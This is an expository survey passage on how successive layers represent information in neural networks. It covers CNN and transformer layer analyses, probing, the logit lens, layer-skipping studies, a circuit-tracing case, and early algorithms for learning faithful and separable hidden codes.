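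The feature hierarchy depends partly on training. Yosinski and colleagues froze the first few layers at random weights and trained the layers above. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more, although the receptive fields had not changed. They note that better settings might have helped, since others had obtained good results with random filters in smaller networks.

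The concepts a network detects also depend on the task it was trained for. Bau and colleagues compared AlexNets trained on different tasks and found the most concepts in those trained to recognise scenes, perhaps because a scene consists of several objects. Networks trained on unlabelled images, for example to predict missing colours or the order of video frames, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The one trained to add colour to black-and-white images had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. In the scene network, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. Units in the last convolutional layer did not first become texture detectors and then object detectors, although two units that later responded to cars and airplanes had first responded to roads.

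Better training can also change which cues a network depends on. Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy without local shape, but a version with the same architecture and a modern training procedure, which includes more varied distortions of the training images, kept 62%. Architecture has some influence too, since some other designs, such as MobileNet and EfficientNet, remained heavily dependent on local shape even with modern training. Burgert and colleagues also found that models for everyday photographs depend most on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture, so the last group has less need for detectors of whole objects.

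## What successive layers do in transformers

Each layer of a transformer adds to a running vector for each token. In a network without skip connections, each layer instead replaces the representation below it, so a later layer can use a feature only if every layer in between has passed it on. A later transformer layer can leave a feature in the running vector unchanged, strengthen it by adding more in the same direction, or erase it by adding the opposite, so a feature that persists through many layers doesn't belong to any one of them. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) reports that most features in the running vector stay much the same from layer to layer. Researchers usually learn a separate list of features for each layer, using a method explained in a later section, and can then match two lists by comparing the direction that represents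 a feature in one layer with the directions used to detect features in the other.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes two compatible views of how layers use this vector. In the circuit view, particular components do specialised jobs and pass their results to others. In the iterative view, each layer slightly improves a prediction that is already forming.

### Similarity between layers in vision transformers

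A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared the layers of such models with those of residual convolutional networks (ResNets). Units in different layers do not correspond to each other, so the researchers compared how the layers arrange the same images. For each layer, they subtracted the average representation and calculated the dot product of every pair of images' representations. If Kᵢⱼ is this product for images i and j in one layer, and Lᵢⱼ is the product in another, the layers' similarity is

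CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The centered kernel alignment score of two layers is 1 if one layer's representations are a rotated or rescaled copy of the other's, and 0 if the representations are unrelated.

The ResNets' layers fell into distinct stages, with little similarity between low and high layers. The vision transformers' representations were much more uniform across layers. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a vision transformer's, so the transformer needed fewer layers to reach similar representations.

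One reason is that attention can combine distant patches from the first layer on. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head uses its own weights to gather information from other tokens. In the lowest layers, some heads gathered information from nearby patches and others from the whole image. The local heads produced features more like those of a ResNet's early layers. Large models learned local heads only when trained on much more data than ImageNet provides, and those that lacked them performed much worse.

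Skip connections are another reason that a transformer's layers resemble each other. Raghu and colleagues trained vision transformers without the skip connections in one block, and the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. Accuracy dropped by only 4% when the block was in the middle of the network.

Two layers can have a high similarity score even when the layers between them contribute a lot. Suppose every layer adds an update with the same statistics as the others but uncorrelated with them. After layer 40, the running vector contains the 30 updates it had after layer 30 and ten new ones. The similarity between a lower layer l and a higher layer m is then l/m, so layers 30 and 40 score 0.75.

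Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, combine the similarities between all pairs of layers into an "effective depth", which is 1 if all L layers are identical and L if they have nothing in common. If the layers' updates are uncorrelated, it is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they tested had effective depths 20–44% below this value, largely because their layers' updates are correlated. Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding that the models waste their layers. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) adds that two layers can have a high CKA while encoding different features.

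### Grammar before meaning

Similarity scores do not show what the layers encode. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used probes on eight labelling tasks to find where linguistic information becomes readable in BERT, a language model that uses the text on both sides of each word.

Information may be spread over several layers, so each probe received a weighted average of the layers and learned the weights. Large weights on high layers suggest that the relevant information is there. Tenney and colleagues also trained a series of probes, each limited to the layers up to a certain depth, and recorded how much each extra layer improved the score. Both measures gave the same order in the 24-layer version of BERT: parts of speech first, then phrases and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which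 expressions refer to the same thing).

This order holds only on average. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while some kinds of semantic information were spread over nearly all of them. For many tasks, the probes could solve most examples within the first seven layers, probably from shallow cues, so a task's average depth depends partly on how many of its examples are easy. The order could also reverse in individual sentences. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, then relabelled it as an organisation, the team, after identifying it as the thing being "smoked".

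Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined this work and found no conclusive evidence that successive layers separate surface, grammatical and semantic knowledge. They used a probe that also accounted for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and found stronger regularities than those associated with depth. They suggest that depth may not be the best way to explain BERT.

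### The logit lens

Language models that predict the next token allow a more direct test, because their output step can also be applied to earlier layers. This step multiplies the final running vector by the unembedding matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, does the same with hₗ, the running vector after layer l:

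pₗ = softmax(W · norm(hₗ)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before the output. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, point out that this amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing.

The lens can mislead. Suppose, for example, that the running vector has three coordinates, and that the output step uses the first as the score for "Austin" and the second as the score for "Texas", and ignores the third. Leaving out the rescaling, if the vector in a middle layer is (1, 2, 5), the lens gives "Texas". If a later layer then adds the third coordinate to the first and sets the third to zero, the vector becomes (6, 2, 0) and the model outputs "Austin". The middle layer already contained the information for "Austin", but in the coordinate that the output step ignores.

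*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that features may be represented differently in different layers. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, trains a linear map plus a constant for each layer to convert that layer's vector into one that predicts the model's final output. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a learned map of this kind raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36 and made one computation visible six layers earlier.

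But the trained map can perform some of the computation of the layers it skips. Curth and colleagues therefore preferred the original lens, because they wanted to measure how close a vector was to giving the answer directly, rather than what later layers would compute from it. Neither lens shows which information the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first in a middle layer, and that information they depend on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

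### The usefulness of middle layers

Successive layers do not always make a representation more useful for other tasks. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the vectors from each layer of several language models to represent texts in 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle. This was also true of Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

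Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer is too specialised for the training task, while middle layers have discarded low-level noise but kept enough information for other purposes. They also measured how evenly a text's token vectors spread over different directions. In models trained to predict the next token, this evenness dropped markedly in the middle layers, where a few directions dominated. It changed less across BERT's layers.

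*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) qualifies this result. It used tasks from the same benchmark and found that scores for classification, retrieval and similarity rose in the early layers, fell in the middle and recovered near the top. The best layer was usually among the last few, though often not the very last. Information about the particular words in the text was hardest to recover in the middle layers, but the semantic scores did not improve there, so a representation can become less tied to wording without representing meaning better.

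The best layer also varies with the model and the data. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that the best layer moves earlier as the new data differ more from the training data. In *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), which compared models on a collection of videos, Gemma 4's layer 13 beat its last layer by 0.17 on a clustering score, but Qwen3-VL did best at its last layer and PE-AV Large at its first video layer. Choosing the wrong layer can distort comparisons between models. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) warns that ranking protein language models by their last layers may partly measure how close each model's last layer is to its best one.

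### Deleting and swapping layers

Veit and colleagues found that residual image classifiers tolerate the loss or reordering of modules. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, did similar experiments on language models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They skipped one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining the model. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, except when the change affected the first layer or, in the Pythia models, the last. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than skipping, so neighbouring layers there often do not depend on each other's output.

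Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed four stages.

| Proposed stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization, in the first layers | Join tokens that belong to the same word or name | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and deleting the first layer ruins the output |
| Feature engineering, up to about the middle | Build features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
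| Prediction ensembling, from about the middle | Turn these features into candidate next tokens | The logit lens approaches the final prediction, and more units raise the probability of particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening, in the last layers | Remove features that are no longer useful and adjust the model's confidence | Units that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it |

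They caution that the stages overlap and that averages over many tokens can hide what happens to a particular kind of token. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) proposes three stages (exploration, selection and refinement) and also treats them as a coarse description.

A layer's stage does not depend only on its distance from the input. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) studied models that send the running vector through the same block of layers several times. The developers of one such model, Ouro 2.6B, made its 48 layers by duplicating the 24 layers of a smaller model. The second half of its block repeats the stages of the first half. Another looped model, Huginn-0125, had no recognisable stages.

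### More steps or smaller steps

If a model can do without many of its layers, depth may not add many steps to its computation. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* whether deeper models compute things that shallower ones cannot, or spread the same computation over more layers. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and grade-school maths problems.

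One study measured the cosine of the angle between each layer's update and the running vector to which it is added. A cosine near zero suggests that the layer is adding something new, a negative cosine suggests that it is erasing something, and a positive cosine suggests that it is strengthening what is already there. Most layers in the first half tended to erase. Around the middle, the updates abruptly switched to strengthening and became smaller relative to the running vector. The measure is crude, since a layer that both adds a new feature and erases an old one appears only to erase.

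Skipping layers gave stronger evidence. When the researchers skipped a layer in the second half of the network, the updates of later layers and the predictions of later tokens changed little. But the prediction of the current token suffered about as much as when they skipped an earlier layer. The second half therefore seems to refine the current prediction in largely independent steps rather than produce intermediate results for later use.

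Csordás and colleagues also calculated the average depth at which layers had their effect, weighting each layer by its influence. This average did not increase for harder maths problems or for questions that required more steps. They then trained linear maps to predict the running vectors of a 48-layer Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 28-layer one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. They concluded that the larger model mostly spreads the smaller one's computation over more layers.

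Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this to more sizes of Qwen 2.5. They measured where the switch from erasing to strengthening occurs, as a percentage of the model's depth, on everyday sentence completion (HellaSwag), school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (AIME24).

| Qwen 2.5 Instruct model | Layers | Everyday sentences | School maths | Competition maths |
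|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28 | 61% | 75% | 71% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 64% | 75% | 68% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 58% | 69% | 65% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the percentage depends little on model size or task difficulty. In all four models, the switch did come later for school maths than for everyday sentences, but it came no later for competition maths than for school maths. The percentage does depend on the measure. It is 86–97% if we instead look for the layer where the logit lens's top five tokens begin to overlap substantially with the final top five. Versions of the models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not use more of their depth, so their better results probably come from the longer text.

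In a more controlled test, Curth and colleagues found some evidence that models do adapt their depth. They used stories containing a chain of two to ten family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth". Each story stops just before the word for how two of the people are related, which the model has to predict. This answer is always a single token, whereas the earlier studies averaged over all the tokens in an answer. In several of the larger models, the correct answer began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. When the researchers swapped activity between versions of a story, models generally used more layers to combine information from longer chains. The effect was clearer in models trained further on the task.

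Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small transformers trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps. The architecture therefore allows computation to adapt to the problem, but general training on text seems to produce only limited adaptation.

Small updates can still matter. Csordás and colleagues cite a study in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a test of general knowledge but a larger effect on maths. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) similarly argues that a layer's output can be partly redundant even when its computation is informative.

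### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Averages over layers cannot show whether a model combines intermediate results in a particular case. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a direct association.

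The researchers built a replacement model, which approximates the original but uses 30 million mostly interpretable features in place of its feed-forward units. They used it to graph how the features active on this text affected one another and the output, and they grouped features with related meanings. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. This group and the "Texas" features together promoted "Austin". The graph also contained shortcuts that contributed to the answer alongside these two steps.

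The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original:

- When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but those promoting capitals hardly changed. The model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features for "capital", those promoting capitals weakened, but "Texas" hardly changed.
- When they suppressed the features promoting capitals, the model completed the text with something other than a capital.

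They then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the text and found the corresponding "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features in the original text, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, since the swap would not have this effect if the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

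This method is less exact than the interchange interventions described earlier, which copy a value that the network produces for another input. To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its original value. Some swaps with places other than US states needed especially strong activation. The method also leaves attention unexplained, and it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the texts they tried.

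The result is compatible with the work of Csordás and colleagues, who looked for a shift to deeper layers as problems got longer. A model can combine two facts in its earlier layers and still lack a general way to use more layers for a chain of ten facts.

### Which senses of abstraction fit

These findings fit the semantic sense of abstraction best, though only for part of the network. On average, features progress from word forms and grammar to meaning, but the last layers shift towards predicting a particular next token, and their representations are often less useful for other tasks. Abstraction therefore roughly rises and then falls from input to output, and the best layer to use depends on the task.

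The evidence for composition is narrower. In the Dallas experiment, the model builds one feature from another and then uses it, but because transformers tolerate swapped layers, we cannot infer the number of steps from the number of layers. The same experiment supports causal abstraction, but only for one text and with a two-step algorithm that leaves out the shortcuts. The evidence for invariance is weaker still. Wording becomes harder to recover in the middle layers, but it is not lost completely, and the loss does not increase steadily with depth.

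## Faithful and ambiguous codes in early learning algorithms

A classifier's hidden layers must at least give different codes to inputs that need different outputs. A layer's representation is faithful if it meets this condition. A code shared by inputs of different classes is ambiguous, or unfaithful. Faithfulness is a weaker condition than linear separability. For example, the four inputs of exclusive-or, taken as codes, are faithful because they all differ, but no single threshold unit can separate the two classes.

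In the late 1980s several physicists built learning algorithms around this idea. They worked with threshold units, which back-propagation cannot train.

### Learning the table of codes

Grossman, Meir and Domany (1988), in *Learning by Choice of Internal Representations*, treated the hidden codes as the thing to learn and the weights as secondary. Their network had one hidden layer and one output unit, and every unit was either on (+1) or off (−1). The codes can be written as a table, with a row for each training input's code and a column for each hidden unit. If the table is correct, the weights are easy to find. Each column lists the outputs that one hidden unit should produce, so that unit can be trained with the perceptron learning rule, the old rule for networks without hidden units. The same rule can train the output unit on the rows.

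A correct table has to meet two conditions: some hidden weights must produce it from the inputs, and some output weights must produce the required outputs from it. Ambiguous codes violate the condition on the outputs, and so do faithful codes that are not linearly separable. With 8 hidden units and 256 training inputs there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible tables, far too many to try. The algorithm therefore alternates between tables that meet one condition and tables that meet the other:

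1. Present every training input to the network, which starts with random weights, and record the hidden codes as the table.
2. Train the output unit on the rows for a limited number of sweeps. If every output is now right, stop.
3. Otherwise, keep the output weights and change the table. In each row that gives the wrong output, pick hidden units at random and reverse an entry if this moves the output unit's sum in the right direction. Continue until the output is right.
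4. Train the hidden units to produce the new table, again for a limited number of sweeps. Whenever an input already gives the right output, replace its row with the code that the network currently produces. If errors remain at the end, keep the weights and return to the first step.

Grossman and colleagues tried the algorithm on three tasks. In one, called contiguity, the output depends on how many separate blocks of 1s the input contains. A network with eight inputs and eight hidden units learned to detect four or more blocks in all 500 runs, after an average of 79 sweeps through the 256 inputs. On a smaller version of the task, extra hidden units sped up learning, whereas they slowed it in published results for back-propagation.

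In the symmetry problem, the network has to recognise patterns that read the same in both directions, and two hidden units are enough for this. With two, the algorithm always succeeded for up to six input units, and in over 90% of runs for eight or ten. Back-propagation failed in hundreds of attempts by the same researchers, although they had not searched its settings thoroughly and others had reported a solution.

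Parity was harder. The algorithm solved it in every run for up to nine inputs when the network had twice as many hidden units as inputs, but it often failed when there were only as many hidden units as inputs, the minimum for this kind of network.

| Inputs, and hidden units | Runs | Runs that solved parity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 62% |
| 4 | 400 | 65% |
| 5 | 130 | 78% |
| 6 | 200 | 23% |
| 7 | 120 | 13% |

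The researchers had no proof that the search always ends in a solution. They also had to choose the number of hidden units in advance.

### The tiling algorithm

In *Learning in feedforward layered networks*, Mézard and Nadal (1989) removed both limitations with an algorithm that adds units and layers until the network makes no errors on the training inputs. They call a set of inputs with the same code a "class", but this section uses "group" to avoid confusion with the categories the network has to tell apart. A group is faithful if all its members need the same output.

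The algorithm builds the network from the input upwards. The first unit in each new layer, the master unit, learns to produce the required output directly from the layer below. If the task is not linearly separable from that layer, the perceptron rule does not converge, so Mézard and Nadal use a variant that keeps the best weights found so far. A master unit that makes no errors becomes the network's output. Otherwise the algorithm adds ancillary units to the layer until every group is faithful. Each ancillary unit learns to divide an unfaithful group, starting with the smallest. A threshold unit can always separate at least two inputs in the group that need opposite outputs, so each new unit splits at least one group, and the layer eventually becomes faithful.

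Exclusive-or is a small example of the procedure. A single unit can classify at most three of the four input patterns correctly. For example, the first master unit might come on when at least one input unit is on.

| Input | Required output | Master unit | Ancillary unit | Sum at the next master unit: master + ancillary − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −, − | − | − | + | −1 |
| −, + | + | + | + | +1 |
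| +, − | + | + | + | +1 |
| +, + | − | + | − | −1 |

The master unit is on for three inputs, which form an unfaithful group because the last one needs a different output from the other two. The ancillary unit learns to separate that input from the others. The layer now has three codes, all faithful, and the next master unit gives the correct output for every input.

Mézard and Nadal proved that if every group in a layer is faithful but the master unit still makes errors, there are weights with which the next layer's master unit makes at least one fewer error. The number of errors therefore reaches zero after a finite number of layers.

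The proof constructs the weights. Suppose the layer has n units, and write a code as c₁, …, cₙ, where c₁ is the state of the master unit. Add a constant c₀ = 1, whose weight serves as the threshold. Choose a code c that the old master unit gets wrong, and let s be its required output, so that c₁ = −s. Connect the new master unit to the old one with weight 1, and to every other unit j, including the constant, with weight λscⱼ. The sum for code c is then

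−s + λsn = s(λn − 1),

which has the right sign if λ is greater than 1/n.

The new weights must not spoil any code that the old master unit got right. Let d be such a code and r its required output, so that d₁ = r. The sum for d has the right sign if

1 + λA > 0, where A = Σ (rdⱼ)(scⱼ), added up over every j except 1.

A has n terms, each +1 or −1. It could equal −n only if rdⱼ = −scⱼ in every term. For the constant this means r = −s, and therefore dⱼ = cⱼ for all the other units. The master unit's states would match too, since d₁ = r = −s = c₁. The codes c and d would then be identical, but a faithful layer can't have identical codes that need different outputs. So A is at least −(n − 2), and λ = 1/(n − 1) satisfies both conditions. In the exclusive-or example n is 2 and λ is 1, which gives the weights in the table.

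For parity with six inputs, the algorithm built one hidden layer with six units. Each hidden unit compares the input with the same six-digit template. Apart from reversed signs, one unit turns on if at least one digit matches, another if at least two match, and so on up to six. The layer reduces 64 inputs to seven codes, one for each possible number of matches, and that number determines the parity. This is essentially the counting code that back-propagation found in 1986. The algorithm also needed as many hidden units as inputs for every other size up to nine, but it needed 11 for ten inputs.

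### Three lines and seven regions

Liou and Yu (1995), in *Ambiguous binary representation in multilayer neural networks*, used ambiguous codes to diagnose networks trained by back-propagation. A chapter from a university course with the same abstract, *The Hidden Tree in Multilayer Network*, works through an example in which each input is a point (x, y) in the plane. The first hidden layer has three threshold units, which compute the sums

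f₁ = −1.3x + 3y − 3.9
f₂ = x + 4y + 3
f₃ = 2.3x + y − 1.3

and output 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. Each unit therefore draws a line across the plane. Three lines can cut a plane into at most seven regions, and all the points in a region share a code.

| Region | Example point | f₁, f₂, f₃ | Code | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | (0, 0) | −3.9, 3, −1.3 | 010 | 1 |
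| Right | (3, 0) | −7.8, 6, 5.6 | 011 | 0 |
| Top | (0, 3) | 5.1, 15, 1.7 | 111 | 1 |
| Upper left | (−3, 3) | 9, 12, −5.2 | 110 | 0 |
| Left | (−5, 0) | 2.6, −2, −12.8 | 100 | 1 |
| Bottom | (0, −2) | −9.9, −5, −3.3 | 000 | 0 |
| Lower right | (3, −3) | −16.8, −6, 2.6 | 001 | 1 |

The eighth code, 101, never occurs. It would require f₁ and f₃ to be positive and f₂ to be negative, which would make f₁ − f₂ + f₃ positive, but this expression equals −8.2 at every point. Two regions that share an edge have codes that differ in one digit, a Hamming distance of 1. In this example, such regions always require different outputs, because the output is 1 exactly when an odd number of hidden units are on.

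Suppose that the central triangle contains training points of both classes, say (0, 0) in one class and (−1, 0) in the other. The first layer gives both points the code 010. Because the upper layers receive only that code, they must give both points the same output, whatever their weights, and the network will misclassify one of them. Only a change in the first layer can separate the two points. This argument does not apply to networks with connections that bypass the first layer, such as the exclusive-or network with one hidden unit.

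Ambiguity can also arise in a later layer. In the chapter's network, the second hidden layer gives regions 111 and 001 the same code, which is harmless because both need an output of 1. If they needed different outputs, the second layer would be ambiguous even though the first was faithful, and retraining the second layer could fix the ambiguity.

The repair procedure therefore works from the lowest layer up. It first trains the network with ordinary back-propagation until the error stops falling, then counts how many training inputs of each class have each code. If it finds ambiguous codes, it trains the lowest layer that has them, leaving the faithful layers below unchanged. If a region remains ambiguous, the procedure pairs inputs in the region with their nearest neighbours from the other class and draws a line between the members of each pair. These lines supply the starting weights for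 new units, and only the new units then learn. A similar test identifies superfluous units by removing a unit and restoring it only if some code becomes ambiguous.

The chapter tests this on two interlocking spirals, one with 209 points and the other with 210. The network had 5 units in its first hidden layer and 25 in its second. Since m lines divide a plane into at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions, the five first-layer units can give the 419 points at most 16 codes, which makes that layer a likely bottleneck. The chapter reports that the repair procedure did significantly better than ordinary back-propagation. It concludes that the method can drastically shorten learning on many kinds of extremely difficult problems, but it tests only the spirals.

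### Premature saturation

Liou and Yu also claimed that ambiguous codes cause premature saturation, a long plateau during training when the error stays high and almost constant. Lee, Oh and Kim (1993), in *An Analysis of Premature Saturation in Back-Propagation Learning*, had attributed it to unsuitable initial weights, whereas Liou and Yu attributed it to poor encoding of the inputs in the lower layers. They argued that small random initial weights make the encoding worse because the boundaries between regions start out crowded near the origin instead of spread over the data.

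An ambiguous code puts a lower limit on the error. If 30 inputs of one class and 10 of the other share a code, the upper layers must get at least 10 of them wrong for as long as they share it. But back-propagation also trains the lower layer, and the limit does not explain why that layer would change slowly.

Vitela and Reifman, in *Premature Saturation in Backpropagation Networks*, attribute such plateaus to stuck output units and explicitly reject the idea that the network is building its internal representations during them. The error signal of a logistic output unit contains the slope of its curve, o(1 − o), where o is the unit's output. The slope is 0.25 when o is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when o is 0.999, so a unit stuck at the wrong end of its range hardly learns. They found that momentum, a common addition to back-propagation that repeats part of the previous weight change, can push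 a unit there early in training. In a network that classified failures in a nuclear power plant, two of the three output units became stuck. One took about 350 training cycles to recover fully, and the other took about 30,000.

Liou's later work also counts against ambiguity as a general explanation for slow learning. In *Geometrical Perspective on Learning Behavior*, Liou, Huang and Kuo (2005) found slow periods in the training of a single unit with two inputs. In one run, all the unit's weights had to change sign, and learning slowed as its boundary passed through the origin. The network had no hidden layer, so ambiguous hidden codes could not have caused the slowdown.

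Newer research traces some plateaus to hidden units that duplicate each other. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Maleknia and Sato, 2026) describes how training can slow near weights at which a smaller network would compute the same function, for example because two hidden units have the same weights. Mizutani and Dreyfus warn in *An analysis on negative curvature induced by singularity in multi-layer neural-network learning* that such a plateau can look like a local minimum. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025), training ended on such a plateau in 10% to 30% of runs with networks without biases, but adding biases removed almost all of these traps. According to Maleknia and Sato, the causes of plateaus in general are still unclear.

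Duplicate units would also tend to make codes ambiguous. If two of the three lines in the example coincided, the plane would have at most four regions instead of seven. Duplicate units could therefore cause both the ambiguity and the plateau. The spirals test cannot rule this out, because the repair procedure also adds new boundaries and changes which layers learn. Ambiguous codes are a useful sign of where a network lacks boundaries, but the evidence that they cause plateaus is weak.

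### Faithful codes and new inputs

A faithful representation is necessary for a layered network of threshold units to classify its training inputs correctly, but it does not ensure that the network will do well on new ones. For example, a lookup table that gives every training input its own code is faithful. Mézard and Nadal suggest a variant of their algorithm that comes close to this, in which each layer consists of a master unit and a copy of the whole input. Every input has its own code in every layer, and the theorem still guarantees that the network will eventually learn its training set.

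They also tested the standard algorithm on functions whose outputs are chosen at random, so the training examples contain no information about the outputs for other inputs. The algorithm learned these functions too, but it needed large networks. With eight inputs, the networks averaged 7 hidden layers and about 55 hidden units, according to Reed and Marks (1999) in *Neural Smithing*. In *Storage capacity of a constructive learning algorithm*, Buhot and Gordon calculated how many hidden units a similar algorithm needs to learn random labels. In one approximation, the number grew in proportion to the number of training examples, and in another it grew slightly more slowly. The network keeps growing in both cases because random labels follow no rule that it could learn.

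Mézard and Nadal hoped networks would generalise better if they had only as many units as the training set required. They tested this on rings of 25 digits, where the network had to decide whether neighbouring digits differed in more or fewer than three places. The algorithm always learned the training set perfectly. On the hardest version, its accuracy on new inputs was lower but improved with more examples. The number of distinct codes fell steadily through most of the layers, so the network was merging inputs rather than simply storing them. But with 600 examples the algorithm used 8.5 layers on average, and it did not find the simple solution of detecting where neighbours differ and counting those places.

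### From equal codes to close ones

The impossibility result applies strictly only to units with a few discrete states. Back-propagation uses graded units, and a logistic unit gives two inputs exactly the same activity only if their weighted sums are equal. Two different inputs share an internal representation only if this happens in every unit, which is very unlikely with random weights. ReLU units are an exception. They output 0 for every negative sum, so all inputs that give every unit in a layer a negative sum share a representation.

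If the three units are logistic, points with the same binary code can still have different internal representations. The representations of (0, 0) and (−1, 0), both in the central triangle, are about 0.21 apart, and a later layer can separate them. If all the weights and biases are ten times larger, the units behave almost like threshold units and the distance shrinks to about 0.000002. The next layer would then need enormous weights to separate the two points, and a little noise would hide the difference. Counting binary codes in a network of graded units, as Liou and Yu did, therefore shows where separation is likely to be difficult, but not that it is impossible.

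Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts also almost surely have different final vectors in language models. They stored the weights of several models with 4 or 8 bits per number and still found no two texts with the same vector. Rounding the activities is more damaging. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the activities of Llama and Qwen models for a large sample of texts. At 8 bits all the vectors remained distinct, but at 4 bits 1,713 pairs of texts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had identical vectors, mostly in the deeper layers. Threshold units are the extreme case of this rounding, with one bit per unit.

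The distance between two vectors determines how much they can be rounded and still stay distinct. If the permitted values are δ apart, rounding moves each coordinate by at most δ/2 and a vector with d coordinates by at most √d × δ/2. Two vectors therefore stay distinct if they are more than √d × δ apart, which is 64δ in a model with 4,096 coordinates. This is a reason to make the codes of different classes far apart and not merely distinct, as the separable internal representation method does.

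## The separable internal representation method

Cheng-Yuan Liou, Hwann-Tzong Chen and Jau-Chi Huang introduced the separable internal representation (SIR) method in *Separation of Internal Representations of the Hidden Layer*. They presented the paper in December 2000 at the International Computer Symposium in Chiayi, Taiwan, according to National Taiwan University's *Selected publications*. A later version of the list links the paper to an undated course chapter with the same title, which describes the method in detail.

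The method trains a hidden layer so that inputs from different classes get codes that are as far apart as possible. Liou, Chen and Huang wanted to prevent ambiguous codes, but distance also makes the next layer's task easier. Suppose a layer has n units, each either −1 or +1, and a unit in the next layer uses one of the layer's codes, c, as its weights. Each position where a code y matches c adds 1 to the unit's sum, and each mismatch subtracts 1, so the sum is n − 2h, where h is the Hamming distance between y and c. If the threshold is n − 2r − 1, the unit turns on exactly when y is within distance r of c. One unit can therefore separate a class from all the others if all of that class's codes are within some distance r of a code c and no other class's codes are.

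Linearly separable classes may not be separable by Hamming distance. In the exclusive-or network, the classes are linearly separable even though two codes of the same class, 000 and 111, differ in every bit. *LLC* (2021) reports from experiments with learned 20-bit codes for classes of photographs that classes separable by Hamming distance are also linearly separable, but that the reverse may not be true.

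### Repulsion and attraction

The chapter first treats the case in which every training input is a class of its own. Training lowers a quantity called the repulsion energy,

E = −½ Σ |y(p) − y(q)|²,

where y(p) is the internal representation of input p and the sum runs over all p and q. The further apart the representations are, the lower the energy. Each unit outputs tanh(s/2), where s is its weighted sum, so its activity stays between −1 and 1 and the representations cannot leave a hypercube with one dimension per unit. Liou, Chen and Huang use ordinary Euclidean distance because it has a slope to follow. At the corners of the hypercube the two measures agree, since the squared Euclidean distance is four times the Hamming distance.

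To push two inputs x and x′ apart, the method changes the weight from input unit j to hidden unit i by

Δwᵢⱼ = (η/2) (yᵢ − yᵢ′) [(1 − yᵢ²) xⱼ − (1 − yᵢ′²) xⱼ′],

where yᵢ and yᵢ′ are the unit's activities for the two inputs and η is the learning rate. Without the slope factors, 1 − yᵢ² and 1 − yᵢ′², the change would be proportional to (yᵢ − yᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′). A weight would then grow when its input and its unit differ in the same direction between the two patterns. The chapter compares this with Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows when the units at both ends are active together.

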